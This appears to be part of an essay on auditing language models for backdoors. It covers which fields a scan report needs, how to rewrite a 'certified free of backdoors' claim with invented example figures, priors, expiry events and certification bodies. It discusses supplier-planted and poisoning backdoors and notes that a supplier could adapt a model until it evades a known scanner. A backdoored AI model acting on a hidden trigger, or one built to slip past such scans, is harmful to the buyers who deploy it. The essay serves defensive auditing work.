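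The example for the lowest level would be a good template for a scan report, because it gives the time spent, the access and the particular ability that the auditor looked for. But a backdoor scan doesn't fit neatly into any of the levels. An auditor who scans downloaded weights has level 3 access to the model, but may know less about the supplier than a level 1 auditor, who can interview some staff. Access to the weights doesn't justify advertising such a scan as "high assurance", because a backdoor planted by the supplier is intentional concealment, which an audit at the lowest level can't detect.

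At the highest level, auditors also check how the company made the model. Complete and tamper-evident training records could expose a supplier's backdoor that no scanner can find in the weights. These records would be less useful against poisoned web text, because the company would have trained on it without knowing it was poisoned.

### What the report should contain

A buyer should ask for at least these fields:

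| Field | What the auditor states |
|---|---|
| Object | A hash for every scanned file, and a list of any files that nobody scanned |
| Dates and access | When the scan took place, when anyone last changed the files, and whether the auditor had the weights, token probabilities or only text |
| Method | The scanner's name, version, release date and settings, the behaviours it tested for, the threshold and when the auditor fixed it |
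| Compute | The hardware, the time limit and any run that reached the limit |
| Result | The highest score and the top candidate triggers, with the reason for dismissing each one |
| Families tested | A detection rate and interval for each family, who measured it and on which models |
| Planted controls | How the auditor made them, how reliably they worked and how many the scanner flagged |
| False alarms | The number of clean copies flagged, and whether anyone dismissed alarms by hand |
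| Families not tested | Plausible attacks without a detection rate, starting with those that could hurt this buyer most |
| Adaptation | Whether the supplier could have run the scanner, and how many versions it submitted |
| Independence | Who chose and paid the auditor, and any ties to the supplier or the scanner's developer |
| Expiry | The events that void the result or change its meaning |

The request for dismissed candidates has a precedent in CSEC's rules for searching databases of known vulnerabilities. Under those rules, the evaluator should report the search terms, the criteria for dismissing irrelevant results, and a shortlist of the vulnerabilities that might matter. A second expert can then disagree with a particular decision without repeating the whole search.

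The report needs a separate field for the auditor's independence because readers tend to assume it. Agreed-upon procedures don't automatically require independence, but the report must state whether any independence requirements applied. Brundage and colleagues say that payment shouldn't depend on the result and that lead auditors shouldn't have a direct financial stake in the company they audit. They add that even a fixed fee leaves a conflict of interest, because an auditor may expect more work after a favourable report. An auditor who also developed the scanner has a further conflict.

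Suppliers sometimes withhold a file. Under the IAASB's assurance standard, an auditor who can't get enough evidence must qualify the conclusion, decline to give one or withdraw. A qualified scan report might read "except for the adapter, which the supplier did not provide". Brundage and colleagues want auditors to go further and draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without an adequate reason.

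A full report could also help a future attacker. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the complete version to the company's board and sometimes to regulators, and publishing a summary for everyone else. For a scan, the buyer should get every field in the table, while the auditor keeps the exact prompts and seeds in a sealed annex that a second auditor can inspect.

### One sentence rewritten

Suppose the company that makes industrial control software receives a report on its new coding agent: "The model is certified free of backdoors." A bounded version, with invented figures, could read:

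> From 7 to 11 December 2026, we ran scanner X (version 2.1) on the weights and adapter listed by hash in Annex A. The scan finished within its limit of 24 hours on one GPU. The highest score was 0.21, below the alarm threshold of 0.5 that we had set beforehand. With the same settings, the scanner flagged 19 of 20 copies of the model with a planted backdoor triggered by a fixed phrase (95% interval: 76 to 99%), 6 of 20 with one triggered by a topic (15 to 52%) and 1 of 20 without a planted backdoor (1 to 24%). We planted every backdoor by fine-tuning, and each made the model write insecure code. We have no detection rate for other behaviours, for backdoors from the original training or for direct edits to the weights. The scanner was released in March 2026 and the supplier delivered the files in September, so the supplier could have tested the model on it before delivery. If it did, the rates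 above do not apply. We cannot rule out a backdoor. This result covers only the listed files and lapses if anyone changes them. The buyer chose us and paid a fixed fee, and we have no financial ties to the supplier or the scanner's developer.

Almost every word of the original sentence had to change. A list of hashes replaced "the model" because the supplier might use the same name for next month's version. A set of dates replaced "is", and those dates also show that the supplier had about six months to try the scanner before delivery.

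The revised sentence replaces "certified" with a description of what the auditor did and the resulting score. "Certified" suggests that the model met a recognised standard, but the original sentence doesn't name one.

The scanner flagged only 6 of 20 topic backdoors, so it would probably miss most backdoors of that kind. Calling the model "free of" backdoors would wrongly imply that the scanner never misses. The intervals account for chance variation from testing only 20 copies, but not for differences between the auditor's backdoors and a real attacker's, so the statement also explains how the auditor made the test backdoors.

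The revised statement replaces "backdoors" with two families of backdoors with one behaviour, so the software company can see that the auditor tested for insecure code but not for leaking credentials. Both matter to the company. The sentence "We cannot rule out a backdoor" is for readers who don't know what an interval means. The sentences about expiry and independence are new.

### Who supplies the prior

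The rewritten statement leaves out the probability that the model has a backdoor, because calculating it requires a prior, which the buyer should supply. The buyer knows what an attacker could gain from its systems and what it plans to let the model do, while the auditor knows the scanner. If the auditor published only a final probability, readers couldn't tell how much of it came from the scan and how much from the auditor's favorable opinion of the supplier.

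Existing practices differ on who assesses the risk. In a financial audit, the auditor assesses inherent risk. In an agreed-upon procedures engagement, readers draw their own conclusions. In the EU's Common Criteria scheme, the European Commission expects the applicant for a certificate to document the product's intended use and analyse the risks of that use. But the applicant will often be the manufacturer, and a supplier shouldn't set the prior probability of its own honesty.

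A buyer can be biased too, especially if the manager who wants the model also estimates the prior. To reduce this bias, the auditor can report the facts that bear on the prior, such as who has held the files and whether the supplier named the original model. The buyer can also write down its estimate before seeing the result. Brundage and colleagues similarly recommend that auditors register their questions, measures and criteria for success before any results are known.

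The auditor can then tabulate the residual probability for several priors and let the buyer choose. Suppose the software company thinks that half of plausible attacks resemble the phrase backdoors, a quarter resemble the topic backdoors and the rest belong to untested families. If its prior is 10 per cent, the residual probability is about 5 per cent if the supplier didn't adapt to the scanner, but still about 10 per cent if the supplier kept trying until a version passed. A table is even more necessary in a report that a supplier commissions for many customers, because no single prior would suit them all.

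### When the result lapses

Security evaluators don't treat their results as permanent. If 30 days pass between the vulnerability assessment and the final report, CSEC wants the evaluator to search the public databases again. In December, the European Commission (2025) amended the EU scheme and defined a major change as one to the product or its environment that may reduce the assurance in the certificate. Such a change should lead to a new evaluation. The Commission also says that new threats can require reassessment of an unchanged product, after which the certification body may confirm the certificate, issue a new one or withdraw it.

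Brundage and colleagues want an AI audit's level of assurance to drop automatically when the assumptions behind it no longer hold. This suits a company that updates its models every few weeks.

A downloaded file is different, because time alone can't put a backdoor into it. A fixed expiry date is therefore less important than a list of events, although a yearly date does at least prompt someone to check whether any of them has happened. It also helps to distinguish events that void the scan from those that change what the buyer should conclude from it:

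| Event | Consequence |
|---|---|
| Someone fine-tunes, quantizes or replaces a listed file | The result no longer applies, and the new files need a scan |
| A host updates the model without showing which files it now runs | The result no longer applies to the hosted service |
| New research finds that the scanner misses more backdoors than the auditor reported | The score stands, but the auditor corrects the detection rate and the buyer recalculates |
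| Someone publishes a scanner that covers another family | The result stands, but a further scan may be worth the money |
| The supplier discloses a break-in that happened before delivery | The result stands, but the buyer raises its prior |
| The buyer gives the model new permissions | The result stands, but a missed backdoor could do more harm, and the auditor may need to test for other behaviours |

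The report should also say who will watch for these events. The buyer can track changes to its own files and permissions, but it probably won't read every new paper on backdoor detection. The auditor could keep a list of past customers and write to them if a detection rate turns out to be wrong.

### Whether anyone should certify models

Reese and colleagues recommend that organisations have a dedicated "AI Red Team" (a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses) or a certification body to test models rigorously before using them in critical systems. In the same summary, they warn that defenders can't be certain a model is completely clean after trying to remove a backdoor.

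The two positions are compatible because a testing body can measure and report risk without declaring a model clean, and the recommendation also calls for a risk analysis. The warning concerns models in which someone has already found a backdoor, so the prior probability of a backdoor was 100 per cent before treatment. An ordinary model with a low prior and a clean scan could well be safer than a treated one. But the warning still counts against any certificate that promises the absence of backdoors, because a scanner that missed a leftover piece of a known backdoor could also miss an unknown one.

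Some kind of certification makes good practical sense. Most buyers can't judge a scanner, and it would be wasteful for each to commission its own tests. Brundage and colleagues loosely estimate that an audit at their lowest level would cost $300,000 to $600,000. In the coding agent example, another scan was worth at most about $25,000 to the buyer. Forty such buyers could split the cost of a $500,000 audit and pay $12,500 each. A certification body could also keep hidden test models, require the same fields in every report and withdraw an auditor's accreditation after careless work.

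The main danger is that everyone comes to rely on the same test. Brundage and colleagues cite Goodhart's law: once a measure becomes a target, people start to optimise it. With backdoors, the result would be worse than superficial compliance, because attackers would adapt to whichever scanner is used for certification. A certification body could reduce but not remove this problem by changing its private tests often and rescanning old models with new methods.

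Gaps in the research are another reason for caution. Reese and colleagues list audio models, reasoning models, larger frontier models and AI agents among the areas that TrojAI covered only partly or not at all. A certification body set up today would therefore have little evidence about the systems that many buyers now want. Microsoft calls its own scanner a single component and not a "silver bullet". It argues that no complex system can guarantee that every risk is eliminated, but that a repeatable and auditable approach can materially reduce risk.

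A certification body could reasonably certify that an auditor is competent, or that a scan followed a published procedure and reached a stated detection rate on hidden models. A certificate can also state its limits, as Common Criteria certificates do. But no one can currently establish that the language models most buyers use are free of backdoors, so a certificate to that effect would be unsupported.

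### Caveats that nobody reads

One objection is that the rewritten statement is too long, at more than 200 words compared with seven in the original. A busy manager will read "below the alarm threshold", tick a box marked "security scan passed" and ignore the rest. Long caveats may even do harm if they protect the auditor from blame while the buyer treats the model as certified.

The objection is fair, and nothing in the auditing standards proves that readers absorb the limits that auditors so carefully state. But it is mainly an argument against badly placed caveats. A short summary can carry the most important ones:

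> The scan raised no alarm. In tests on copies of this model, the scanner caught 19 of 20 backdoors triggered by a phrase but only 6 of 20 triggered by a topic. A supplier familiar with the scanner could have evaded it. This result alone is not enough reason to let the model publish updates.

This summary takes about 50 words, and a reader who stops after the first two sentences still learns that the scanner misses some backdoors. Readers are also less likely to skip a count such as "6 of 20" than a general warning that no scan is perfect, which they have seen in many other security reports. The IAASB allows such summaries if they are clear and not misleading, and if the report states that they don't replace the full text.

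The last sentence of the summary is for the manager who reads only the recommendation. It expresses the caveats as a decision about permissions, so the company can act on them even if nobody there looks at the intervals. The buyer can also change the form where the manager ticks the box, adding fields for the hashes, the untested families and the permissions the result supports. Someone then has to open the report to fill it in.
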